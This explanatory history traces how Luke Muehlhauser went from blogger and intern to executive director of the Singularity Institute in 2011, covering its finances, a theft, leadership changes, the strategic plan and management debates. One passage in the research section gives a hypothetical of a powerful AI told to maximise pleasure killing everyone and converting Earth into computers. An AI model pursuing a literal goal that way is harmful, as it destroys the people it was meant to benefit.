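# Luke Muehlhauser's rise to executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2011

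## What was the Singularity Institute in early 2011, and who ran it?

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute in November 2011, seven months after he started there as an intern. Until then people knew him mainly for his blog, Common Sense Atheism, and his many posts on Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality. The institute was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that studied the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, and Muehlhauser led it until 2015.

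Just before Luke Muehlhauser arrived, the Singularity Institute was ten years old. It had a popular annual conference, a few full-time employees, and a president, Michael Vassar, whose interests went well beyond AI. It was still trying to recover about $118,000 lost to theft.

### Purpose and output

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins incorporated the institute on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute said on its first tax form that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

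The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a smarter-than-human AI that benefits society because it wants what people want. The interest in self-improvement came from a prediction in Vassar's letter at the front of the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). He wrote that once machines surpass people at designing AI, they will be able to improve their own intelligence repeatedly, which could quickly lead to agents vastly more intelligent than any human. The institute called this process an intelligence explosion. Vassar expected unprecedented well-being if the resulting agents had stable and beneficial goals. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and he began to worry that such agents might lack these goals.

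The institute changed course several times in its first decade. In 2001 it launched a new programming language, Flare, as a step towards building a superhuman AI, but it had cancelled the project by 2003. Later it helped to fund OpenCog, an AI software project led by Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. By 2010, according to Timelines, its official mission had changed to cover the theory of safe self-improving AI, a research community to work on that theory and, more loosely, anything that would raise humanity's chance of surviving future technology, which left room for projects with little connection to AI.

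In the plan, the institute's staff cited publications, a conference and a website as what it had accomplished in ten years.

The publications began with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Later publications included a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk and a 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how a rational agent should choose. Younger researchers had started to speak at academic meetings. In 2009, for example, Carl Shulman presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions at a European conference on computing and philosophy.

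The conference was the Singularity Summit, first held at Stanford University in 2006. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people a year and speakers such as Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Yudkowsky started the website, Less Wrong, in February 2009, initially filling it with his own essays. Two years later, the Singularity Institute counted more than 100,000 unique visitors to the site a month and local groups in over two dozen cities. Many of the people who came to work at the institute for a few months had first heard of it through Less Wrong.

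### Staff and money in February 2011

Much of what is known about the institute's daily workings at this time comes from the notes of Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors. He interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff in February 2011. Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, then added comments and corrections to the notes.

Yudkowsky was turning his Less Wrong essays into two books on rationality. He also planned to attend a conference on general AI at Google, where he hoped to make connections for a future Friendly AI team. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for the Google conference. Murray ran the fellows program, which brought in outsiders for a few months at a time. Muehlhauser would soon arrive through this program. The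 fellows were working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

Everyone involved treated the money figures in the notes as rough estimates. Yudkowsky, the founder, earned about $80,000 a year; Vassar, the president, $60,000; Willey, $50,000; and Salamon, $36,000. The fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for room and board and some stipends of $1,500. Together, the salaries and the program cost roughly $406,000 a year, out of total spending that the staff put at around $500,000. They estimated income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel.

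The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give higher numbers. In 2010 the institute took in $914,898 and spent $644,669. Income from the Summit explains only some of the difference, because contributions alone came to $756,002. The staff seem to have underestimated both income and spending, which suggests that nobody in the interview had the accounts at hand. The institute was better off than they thought. In 2011 spending rose by almost half, to $955,744, slightly more than the year's income.

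Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to more activity. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding, but said it could go toward better living and working space, a project of Vassar's, and eventually a Friendly AI team that might cost several million dollars a year. This was an odd position for a charity that had finished a fundraising drive only the month before, in which the donors Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match gifts up to $125,000.

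Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a friendly one, if it came first, would be enormously beneficial, but he doubted that this particular team could bring that about. He saw few achievements he would call "impressive", such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy, and few eminent people who endorsed the institute outright. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as endorsers. They conceded that they had little else of the kind, partly because they had changed direction so often, and gave Flare as an example. They resisted seeking patents and products because they thought published advances in general AI might help someone build a dangerous one. Both sides rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world would by itself justify donations.

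That spring, a second outsider, Brandon Reinhart, studied the institute's tax forms to decide whether to donate, and he came to a more favorable conclusion. He published his findings in a long Less Wrong post, *SIAI* (2011), short for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organization's full name. He found that the institute had run a surplus in every year since 2002 except 2008, that officers' pay had fallen even as programs grew, and that the Summit had begun to make money. He judged the use of funds "highly efficient" and decided to donate.

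Reinhart worried that the reserves would not cover a year of operation and that a few rich people supplied most of the revenue. In 2007, three donors, including Thiel, had given a total of $323,000. Reinhart acknowledged that he was an amateur at this kind of work. In his first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), he counted one program expense as an extra payment to Yudkowsky, who corrected him in the comments. A larger limit on his verdict is that he relied on tax forms, which record where money went but show very little about how well anyone managed the staff or what the research was worth.

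### Vassar as president

Vassar introduced himself as president in February 2009. He followed Tyler Emerson, who had been executive director since 2004 and had started the Summit and won Thiel's support. The institute then had no executive director until Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky, the obvious alternative, wrote in 2012 that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

Vassar was good with people. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky counted him among those who think "critically and analytically about how to accomplish as much good as possible". One commenter on Reinhart's examination could not talk to Vassar by phone for more than ten minutes before another call came in. In a discussion that began in May 2012, a colleague connected with the fellows program credited him with keeping up the institute's public image well enough to draw academics such as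 the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter into the subject. The strategic plan offers some support for this, describing Chalmers as a Summit speaker who went on to do important work on the institute's problems. But Vassar signed the letter that opens the plan, so it is hardly independent evidence.

The same colleague described Vassar, the president, as stretched close to burnout. As the colleague remembered it, Vassar relied on skills from his earlier business career and did not set out to learn the ordinary practices of a well-run nonprofit. He focused instead on the larger question of why people inside and outside the institute kept acting against their own interests in the face of risks to human survival.

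The staff told Karnofsky that Vassar also wanted to organise good thinkers to solve many kinds of important problems beyond AI, and that he was working on a "Persistent Problems Group". It would assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood topics such as diet and nutrition. As Murray understood it, the group would also run experiments, with promising young scientists working full time, free of teaching and grant applications. The staff thought success would help the institute by showing outsiders that there is a general skill of making sense of the world and that this group had it.

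The group needed money, and the staff could not yet tell Karnofsky whether it would be part of the institute. The notes puzzled some Less Wrong readers. One could not see what the project had to do with the institute's core mission, and another asked why such a panel would do better than the scientists who already write survey papers. The institute's mission was broad enough to include the project, but Karnofsky listed only four salaried full-time employees, so the time its president spent on nutrition research was a significant loss.

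### The theft and the repairs already under way

In its tax filing for 2009, the institute reported that a contractor had stolen $118,803 and that the theft was discovered in November 2009. Willey told Karnofsky that the institute's gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, so the loss was nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

Timelines collects other accounts of the theft, which differ. In December 2009 police recorded a loss of only $51,000. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2012 that someone had stolen $118,000 in 2010 "before SI noticed". Two months later the institute blamed two former employees, whereas the filing had mentioned one contractor. The institute said that court judgments required both to repay the full amount and that it had recovered several thousand dollars by then.

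The filing is more reliable on the date because the institute prepared it much closer to the event. Willey, who uncovered the theft, also places the discovery in November 2009. Muehlhauser arrived seventeen months later and probably misremembered the year. The sums agree once rounded, apart from the police figure, which dates from the first weeks of the case and may cover only part of the loss. It is less clear whether one person or two took the money, though the later statement was made with the benefit of the court proceedings.

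The money that went missing was a large sum for such a small organisation. A commenter on Reinhart's draft understood that the contractor's job required access to the accounts and that the controls on that access were too weak. Muehlhauser similarly blamed a lack of monitoring.

Willey started at the institute as an intern in September 2009, found the theft in November, became chief compliance officer in December and was chief operating officer by April 2010. Muehlhauser later credited her with building a "real" board and with starting monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December. He said she also began tracking the Summit's expenses and finding sponsors for it, and played a major part in cancelling programs that returned little for their cost.

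The board also changed. By the spring of 2011, according to a commenter on Reinhart's examination, it consisted of three major recent donors along with Vassar and Yudkowsky. Its members could check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. So the institute had begun to address its worst financial weakness before Muehlhauser had any say in it.

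Muehlhauser recalled in 2012 that when he began as an intern he felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". He listed a donor database that was broken or missing, an accountant's recommendations that nobody followed, and very little direct management of staff. He was by then the director and was defending his own record, so he had a reason to make the earlier years look bad. He had also written that the institute had no strategic plan before September 2011, although the plan with Vassar's letter is dated August 2011. A colleague corrected him, recalling several earlier attempts at a plan that had taken somewhere between 400 and 1,800 hours of work. Each time, the people involved gave up when they saw how long it would take to finish.

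## How did Muehlhauser go from blogging to a research job at the institute?

Muehlhauser came to AI through arguments about God. He grew up an enthusiastic evangelical Christian and gave up his faith in January 2007, after reading about the historical Jesus, science and philosophy. In an interview the institute published in September 2011, he said it disturbed him how confidently he had believed something "so thoroughly wrong". He stopped trusting his intuitions and began to study common errors in reasoning, including confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the affect heuristic (judging by feeling). He also studied the mathematics of good reasoning, including Bayesian updating, a rule for how far new evidence should change a belief.

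### Common Sense Atheism and its podcast

Muehlhauser started the blog Common Sense Atheism in late 2008, while he worked setting up computer networks for businesses in Los Angeles. He had studied psychology at university but left without a degree. Danaylov (2012) discussed criticism of this with him in *Luke Muehlhauser*, after he had become director. He used the blog to teach himself philosophy in public, answering the best arguments he could find for God's existence, reviewing books, and trying to work out a moral theory that did not need God.

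He defended desirism, a theory that judges a desire by whether it tends to fulfil or thwart other desires, and devoted a podcast to it, Morality in the Real World. The Christian blog Triablogue (2011) called desirism the "rotting foundation of his moral vision".

Muehlhauser criticised atheists too. According to a reader's review of the blog, also titled *Common Sense Atheism* (2011), he argued that some atheists are biased because they do not want God to exist, just as theists have their own bias. He also thought atheists lost debates partly because they made bad arguments and misunderstood the other side. The reviewer admired his rigor and even-handedness but found some topics too abstract and far from atheism. By June 2011, the reviewer had noticed that Muehlhauser spent "an enormous amount of time" on Yudkowsky's writings.

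His better-known podcast was Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot, in which he interviewed philosophers and other scholars, mostly about the divide between Christianity and atheism. Ubook's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* lists episodes from the winter of 2009–2010 in which Graham Oppy discussed the state of philosophical atheism and Richard Otte discussed evil and miracles. The show ran to 90 episodes, according to Skeptic Ink's *complimentary earplugs part 9 of 100* (2012).

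The anonymous philosophy of religion blogger exapologist called Muehlhauser's podcast "required listening" in *lukeprogs excellent podcast* (2010). The Secular Frontier's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010) recommended it more cautiously, noting that the sound was sometimes poor and that Muehlhauser made "rookie mistakes" such as leaving the intro music running, but that the discussions went deeper than those on most podcasts. These recommendations all come from critics of religion, who were likely to enjoy the show. The guest list is better evidence of his standing, since professional philosophers kept agreeing to long interviews with him even though he had no degree.

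### From Less Wrong to Berkeley

His reading on rationality led him to Less Wrong, where he came across a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Muehlhauser later recalled that he thought about it for a week, looked up the counterarguments and decided that such an event was nearly inevitable if science kept advancing. He mostly stopped writing about religion and read all of Less Wrong.

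In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, from December 2011, Muehlhauser explained how his new subject, the intelligence explosion, connected with his old one, rationality. When he first met the arguments about an intelligence explosion, he thought rationality must matter far more than he had supposed. People can't try a dozen intelligence explosions and learn from the failures, so they have to reason correctly about the first one in advance.

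He was soon writing for the site. One series of posts dealt with metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what words like "good" and "right" mean and whether moral facts exist. He thought the answers mattered for AI. He told Michael Anissimov, who interviewed him for MIRI, that if moral facts exist, an AI should presumably respect them. If they do not, people's moral attitudes are still part of what they value, so an AI's designers would have to take those attitudes into account.

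He also told Anissimov, as an example of this reasoning, that practical advice can follow from facts alone, though philosophers often say that facts cannot imply what anyone ought to do. He considered this step trivial, because "if you want Y, you ought to do X" only means that doing X makes Y more likely. He left open whether moral obligations reduce to facts in the same way.

Other posts summarized research for people who had not read it, including one on how to be happy and a survey of recent work in neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain values options and chooses between them. Many of his articles became popular. Anissimov said that Muehlhauser came to the institute's attention when he gained more than 10,000 karma points "very quickly". Readers of Less Wrong award karma by voting, so it measures popularity and is little evidence of whether a specialist would agree with the posts.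 But the site's readers were also a main source of the institute's recruits and donations, so a popular writer was valuable to it.

Muehlhauser still did not think he was "special enough" to apply, even for an unpaid place, until Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, persuaded him over Skype. Muehlhauser said he became executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute, which puts that contact in about February 2011. In March he wrote a post urging the institute to publish in cognitive science journals. In April he left his job, moved to the Bay Area and became a visiting fellow.

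### A summer of unpaid work

His first large project was the Rationality Minicamp, a week-long course held in Berkeley from May 28 to June 4. He organised it with Anna Salamon and taught some of the classes. The announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), listed eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risks (those that could cause human extinction). Students would practise making rough numerical estimates, apply probability theory to daily life, and work on their body language and fashion. Muehlhauser taught the fashion sessions.

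The institute paid for everything except travel, hoping that some of the students would later research these risks or fund such research. It received 112 applications for just over 20 places. It held the camp partly because the house it had rented for a longer course, the nine-week Rationality Boot Camp, came with a free week at the beginning. Muehlhauser taught at the Boot Camp too.

He also wrote an introduction for newcomers, the Intelligence Explosion FAQ, and built a website on the subject for academics, IntelligenceExplosion.com.

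Muehlhauser probably learned the most about the institute from developing its strategic plan. He said he spent more than a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation, and that the board then ratified it. The staff had abandoned their earlier attempts after hundreds of hours of work.

The comparison makes his work look somewhat more impressive than it was. His hundred hours seem to cover only his own time, and Helm helped with the writing. A colleague who defended the earlier attempts said they had also given the staff a shared understanding of their options, so some of the thinking was done before he began asking questions. Even so, he finished within about five months of arriving, having discussed the institute's work with every member of staff.

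The institute published the plan on August 26. In the accompanying notice, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), it described the release as part of a wider effort at transparency. The Less Wrong announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), gave special credit to Helm and Muehlhauser. One reader who had found the GiveWell interviews disappointing had not intended to donate that summer, but gave $500 after reading the plan. Another asked why the institute planned to hand its rationality training to a separate organisation but keep the Singularity Summit. The reply was that the Summit might follow one day, but the training was the higher priority.

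### The appeal to fund his salary

Two days before the plan came out, Yudkowsky asked Less Wrong readers to help fund Muehlhauser's work at the institute. In *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011), whose title uses Muehlhauser's screen name, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute "desperately needs someone who is not me" to write material based on cognitive science. Donors could put "Luke" in the comment field. As part of the institute's summer fundraising challenge, other donors would match gifts made until August 31, up to a total of $125,000.

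Yudkowsky listed what Muehlhauser could do as a full-time employee:

- write research papers, including a chapter with Helm that the publisher Springer had already accepted for a book on the singularity, and a paper on existential risk and philanthropy with a researcher at Columbia University
- write a report on the unsolved problems of Friendly AI
- finish the metaethics series with an open project in which readers would work on the remaining problems together
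- go on writing introductory material and articles for Less Wrong, teaching courses, and giving talks at universities and technology companies

The model for the open project was Polymath, in which mathematicians solved a hard problem together in a blog's comments in 2009. One reader thought the open project alone, if well run, would be worth a salary.

The challenge stood at $31,000 when Yudkowsky posted. One reader gave $10,000 and another pledged $1,000 a month, and by August 28 the total was $103,235. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to Muehlhauser. The deadline was close, the institute counted a monthly pledge at its full yearly value, and the strategic plan appeared in the same week. Yudkowsky had also promised readers of his Harry Potter fan fiction an early chapter if the challenge reached $50,000. Muehlhauser later estimated that the fan fiction brought in a fifth to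 a quarter of the money raised that summer.

Some readers questioned the appeal. One wondered why donations for Muehlhauser should be separate from other donations. Another pointed out that donors could not weigh his salary against the alternatives because nobody had told them what those were.

The longest argument was about the Minicamp, which Yudkowsky had called "highly successful" when listing Muehlhauser's achievements. A persistent critic, Silas Barta, asked for evidence. One of the organisers answered that the students and a comparison group had filled in a long survey on income, happiness and relationships, and would do so again after a year. But the comparison group were applicants who had passed the first screening and failed the final one, so any later difference might only show that the organisers had picked promising people. Muehlhauser cited enthusiastic exit surveys and said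 he didn't have time to write them up. He also conceded that readers were right to be sceptical, since they had seen almost no evidence.

A colleague at the institute then explained that "success" had meant something closer to the success of a party or conference. Muehlhauser had "pulled off an event" that nearly everyone was glad to have attended. The colleague saw this, along with his ability to finish projects, learn fast and get on with people, as a reason to hire him. There was good evidence for the narrower claim. Several students wrote in to praise him, and one ranked the camp among the two most life-altering workshops they had attended.

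It is less clear whether the course made anyone more rational. A former visiting fellow in the same discussion had also expected his stay to change his life, but found that most of the effects faded within months. In a 2012 discussion of the next camps, *minicamps on rationality and awesomeness*, an organiser wondered whether quoting the testimonials and survey data had misled people into expecting too much. A student from 2011 replied that the camp had improved him in several ways, and first mentioned that he now dressed better. Yudkowsky's appeal was also reworded, and now describes the Minicamp as "well-received".

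### The September job and the research

The board hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development on September 1, 2011. Muehlhauser said in the MIRI interview that the institute did not hire people until they had done "quite a bit of volunteer work". Helm had built a donor database, worked on the finances and raised money. Carl Shulman had joined the paid research staff shortly before them.

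The summer challenge had raised $250,000 by then, including the matching money. More than 40 people gave at least $1,000, and nobody gave more than $25,000. Muehlhauser put the cost of the eight full-time staff at $368,000 a year, so the money was enough to cover them for about eight months.

He told Anissimov that his main research topic was "friendliness content", the question of what exactly an AI would have to want to benefit people. He thought the answer had to be very precise, because an AI would do what its programmers specified even if they had meant something else. For example, if programmers told a very powerful AI to maximise pleasure, it might kill everyone, turn the Earth's resources into computers and fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience forever. The instruction leaves out other things people value, like novelty and exploration.

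Muehlhauser's approach began with neuroscience. Researchers had long inferred people's values from their behaviour, which is difficult because people act in such complicated surroundings. Brain scanning and other new techniques now let neuroscientists observe more directly how the brain assigns value. He said they had found neurons that seem to encode how much value a person expects from each action they consider, and had learned much about how the brain revises those values with experience.

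This would only be a start, because the brain does not seem to hold a consistent set of preferences. Researchers would have to extract one, using methods economists and computer scientists had developed to infer preferences from choices. Then they would have to extrapolate it to find what people would want if they knew more and were more rational. Muehlhauser gave the example that he wanted to eat salty food all day but wished he didn't, and he did not want an AI to act on the craving. He listed as an open question whether the extrapolated values of any two people, let alone all people, would agree.

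When asked for a concrete example of progress, Muehlhauser cited his summary of neuroeconomics, which he had written because other researchers in his field did not yet know the material. One finding was that the brain records how much value it expects from each option, rather than only ranking the options. He believed this avoided Arrow's impossibility theorem, a proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few basic standards of fairness. His conclusion was premature, because combining different people's values also requires a common scale for comparing amounts between brains, and he did not say where that scale would come from.

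Muehlhauser made no large claims for his research. He said that he had "only just begun", that research on open problems was one of many things he did, and that only time would tell whether the neuroeconomics was relevant. The understanding of Friendly AI was so primitive, he said, that nobody could be sure which fields would matter. Most of the open problems were in mathematics and philosophy, and the new researchers the institute wanted were "mathematicians, mostly", which Muehlhauser was not. Yudkowsky had asked donors to pay for someone who could explain cognitive science to a wide audience, and the one research contribution Muehlhauser named was work of that kind.

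## What changed in the leadership in November 2011, and why was Muehlhauser chosen?

Muehlhauser worked as a research fellow for only about nine weeks. On the evening of November 6, 2011, California time (04:58 UTC on November 7), he announced on Less Wrong that he was the institute's new executive director and invited questions. He later said he posted the invitation "literally hours" after getting the job, so he was probably appointed on November 6.

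### The months before the appointment

Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, resigned at the end of the summer. Muehlhauser said in his December video Q&A that Murray left for a business opportunity related to his interest in making people more effective.

The Singularity Summit followed in New York on October 15 and 16. *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (Anissimov, 2011) reports that it brought in more than $300,000, about a third each from Jaan Tallinn, other donors and ticket sales. Anissimov wrote that after the Summit, Vassar "moved on to help found Personalized Medicine", a new company, and Muehlhauser became executive director. By December the institute had about $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000, so a shortage of money probably didn't force the change.

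### What happened to Vassar

Vassar, who had left a startup to become president, was now leaving the institute's daily management for another startup. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), he described himself as the founder and former chief strategist of SirGroovy.com, an online music licensing firm.

Muehlhauser said in December that Vassar would keep the title of president because he would continue networking and spreading the institute's mission. But he added that Vassar would no longer take a salary, "and that was his idea, several months ago". Taken literally, "that" refers only to giving up his salary. Muehlhauser did not say who first suggested that someone else should run the institute.

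The staff numbers fit this account. Muehlhauser counted eight full-time staff in September. Anissimov listed seven in December and left out Vassar, though he still called Vassar "our President". The payroll fell by less than Vassar's salary of about $60,000, but Anissimov's figure was rough and other people's pay may have risen.

Vassar remained president only until January 2012, according to a biography on Edge, a website that publishes scientists and other thinkers. Timelines also dates his departure to 2012. The month comes from the biography alone, but it is consistent with what his colleagues wrote in December.

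Vassar's business went by up to three names. Anissimov called it Personalized Medicine. A year later, in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff thanked "past SI president Michael Vassar" for his part in the Summit and said he was now with Panacea Research. In March 2013 he was with MetaMed. The technology news site The Next Web covered MetaMed's public launch in *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013).

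These were probably all one company. The best evidence is that Tallinn had much the same job at Personalized Medicine and MetaMed. A CV from May 2012, Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn* (2012), lists him as a co-founder of Personalized Medicine from 2011, responsible for its technical architecture and overall strategy. *MetaMed*, a Less Wrong post about the company, lists him as its chairman and chief technology officer. The case for Panacea depends on timing, since Vassar formally started MetaMed in August 2012 and would have been involved in two businesses at once that December if Panacea was separate.

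The nearest thing to Vassar's own account is an interview in Pogorelc's 2013 news article *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. He said he had the idea for MetaMed while president of the institute, working with outstanding scientists whose abilities he thought society underused. MetaMed's doctors, researchers and statisticians searched the medical literature on behalf of patients with complex conditions and wrote each patient a ten-page report. Prices started at around $5,000.

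This sounds a lot like the Persistent Problems Group, the expert panel Vassar had wanted to set up at the institute. He seems to have left to do as a business what he had been trying to do inside a charity. That makes it more believable that he wanted the change, although he did not discuss in the interview how he gave up the presidency.

There is also little sign of a quarrel. Tallinn donated to the institute the same autumn he was helping to found Vassar's company, MetaMed. Thiel invested $500,000 in MetaMed and kept funding the institute until 2015. MetaMed closed that year after what Constantin, a member of its founding team, called "a lot of mistakes due to inexperience" in *Personalized Medicine For Real*.

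### Why the institute chose Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser said that the institute needed someone to run it and that he was "the favorite choice for the job", but he did not say who favoured him. There is no record of the board's deliberations, including whether it considered anyone else or whether Vassar, a board member that spring, took part in the decision.

Muehlhauser was probably chosen because his work that summer on the strategic plan and the Minicamp had shown that he could finish projects and get on with people. He listed similar qualities when he described whom the institute promoted: people who are hard-working, competent, easy to work with and committed to reducing existential risk.

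Muehlhauser had no management experience, and he hesitated. In May 2012 he recalled feeling "significant ambiguity aversion" about the job, meaning a reluctance to gamble when the odds are unknown. He then found that he could solve almost every problem by reading what experts say about it, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

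Some Less Wrong readers worried about the choice. One asked whether so many staff changes were a sign of instability, and another asked whether an executive director who had recently been "just an intern" would hurt the institute's standing. "Not really," Muehlhauser answered. He thought the problem, if any, was how quickly he had risen, and he said the institute did not expect people to "pay their dues" before giving them responsibility. Amy Willey's career supports this, since she had gone from intern to chief operating officer in about seven months.

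But this answer was about how the institute treated its staff, and the reader had asked what outsiders would think. Holden Karnofsky's reaction is better evidence of that. Six months later he was still a severe critic of the institute, but he wrote that he had a generally positive impression of its new leadership. One Less Wrong commenter counted the appointment in the institute's favour, because hardly any established organisation would hand control to an untrained intern with "essentially zero external status".

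Muehlhauser admitted that the research team "took a hit" when he was promoted. Donors to Yudkowsky's August appeal had paid for a writer, but by November the institute was using him as a manager. Muehlhauser came to think that management suited him better. In 2012 he wrote that his papers barely counted as original research and that insights into Friendly AI would probably have to come from somebody else, but that he seemed "to have some skills with" fixing an organisation.

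Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, also praised his management, writing in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that the institute had "improved greatly under Luke's guidance". This is only weak evidence that the board chose well, because an incoming director has good reason to be polite about the outgoing one.

### The argument over money and management

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Muehlhauser largely accepted what Karnofsky said about the institute's "past organizational competence". In the Less Wrong discussion of the post, Muehlhauser listed improvements made since September 2011, and Yudkowsky added that they "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than in earlier years.

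Muehlhauser disagreed with him in public, pointing out that a donor database, a strategic plan, staff worklogs and a few people watching the bank accounts cost very little. Better bookkeeping and a new website cost less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AI research and apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. He wrote that the missing practices were "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book", a reference to the beginner's guide *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He thought the barrier to many of these things had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than money.

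This was a harsh diagnosis of an organisation that taught rationality. Muehlhauser thought a person's general rationality helps predict whether they will succeed at an entirely new kind of project. He wondered whether his colleagues were good at forming accurate beliefs but bad at achieving their goals.

One commenter doubted that the idea was useful, arguing that people who want advice on running an organisation should ask someone who has run one successfully, and that how rational that person is in general hardly matters. On this view, the institute had lacked an experienced manager. But Muehlhauser was not an experienced manager either, and he had made progress by looking things up and asking for help. His case suggests that willingness to learn mattered more than experience.

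Yudkowsky then said he had not meant to blame the institute's difficulties on a lack of funds. He had known that he could not run the organisation himself, and the other people he had hoped would run it "didn't succeed in doing so either". Money had kept the institute going long enough to hire Muehlhauser, and had let it take risks such as "paying Luke to stay on for a while" well before anyone knew he would become executive director. After the two talked, Muehlhauser wrote that several of Yudkowsky's apparent mistakes now looked more excusable.

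The institute's accounts mostly support Muehlhauser's view that it could have afforded the cheap reforms. In 2010 it took in about $270,000 more than it spent, enough to pay for a donor database. A colleague recalled that it also paid a part-time accountant roughly $33,000 a year, and that the staff informally expected her to notice any theft, but she missed one. But good administrators, such as Willey, also cost money.

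Yudkowsky's account is partly right. According to Timelines, he was telling a mailing list as early as April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director, which fits his claim that he knew his limits. He was less fair to Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had won Thiel's support, since the institute relied heavily on Thiel's money to survive. His remark about paying Muehlhauser early is the weakest part, because Muehlhauser drew a salary for only about nine weeks before his promotion, and the institute had appealed to donors specifically to fund that salary.

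Once Yudkowsky had restated his position, he and Muehlhauser had little left to disagree about. Funding had let the institute survive without good management but had not produced good management. Muehlhauser also agreed that the institute now needed more money because it had become better at using it.

Unfamiliarity with the beginner's guide explained less than Muehlhauser had suggested. He had heard that the institute's leaders never read it, but another commenter reported that Yudkowsky had read it in 2000, while founding the institute. A colleague connected with the fellows program remembered Anna Salamon working through beginners' books on management and productivity when she ran the program. So the leaders had at least some of the advice but had difficulty acting on it. The colleague thought people were exhausted by other problems and hoped that someone better suited would deal with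 this one.

Some readers thought the institute's disorder was ordinary. One had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities take years to become professional organisations, and said the necessary changes always look obvious afterwards. Another guessed that the institute had been well below average for a surviving nonprofit but about average for a newly founded one. This reader suggested that most badly run nonprofits close because they never find a donor like Peter Thiel.

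Others were more troubled. One asked whether an institute that had neglected basic advice about management might also be neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Muehlhauser's candour gave critics such material, but it doesn't seem to have harmed his position. He reported that nobody at the next board meeting reprimanded him or even questioned him about his comments.

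### Whether the fellows program was meant to find managers

The commenter John Maxwell doubted that the institute had been looking for people like Muehlhauser and Helm. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to thank donors for funding the institute until it "stumbled across" employees who cared about running it well.

The colleague connected with the fellows program partly agreed, but said the program had existed mostly to find such people. It was supposed to introduce newcomers to the institute's ideas and prepare them for useful roles, including those of the existing managers. The colleague wrote that everyone knew better managers existed and wished one of them would take over.

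Someone who had offered to help the institute directly did not believe this. This person recalled that the program gave its fellows points mainly for gaining karma on Less Wrong or writing conference papers. Fellows got no points for improving the organisation or becoming managers, and the only administrative work that counted was cleaning the house and giving people rides. When this person first offered to help, they were told that they were "too competent" for the work and should start another business instead.

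The program did produce managers, since Muehlhauser and Helm had both been visiting fellows and held two of the institute's senior posts by the end of 2011. But the scoring system is better evidence of the program's purpose than a colleague's recollection, especially one from after the program had happened to produce a director. Muehlhauser would have scored well for his karma and his writing. The institute seems to have recruited him for his writing and learned only later that he could manage.

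## What did Muehlhauser say he would do first, and how much was done by the end of 2012?

Muehlhauser became director with a list of aims already in print, since he had spent the summer helping to write it. In the strategic plan, the staff of the Singularity Institute adopted three core strategies: solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, bring in more people and money, and make the organisation work better. Under these they listed twenty goals, and they named four top priorities for 2011 and 2012:

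- public-facing research on how to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well, which would also make the institute more credible to donors and researchers
- outreach, education and fundraising, including Yudkowsky's books on rationality
- a more effective organisation, run by the standard practices of good nonprofits
- the Singularity Summit

The plan set no deadlines for the twenty goals. Muehlhauser later remembered that he had hoped to reach most of them by the end of 2012 but knew the institute could not afford them all. In May 2012 Karnofsky complained that the institute had still not committed to clear measures of success. He found its goals either very basic, such as a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers.

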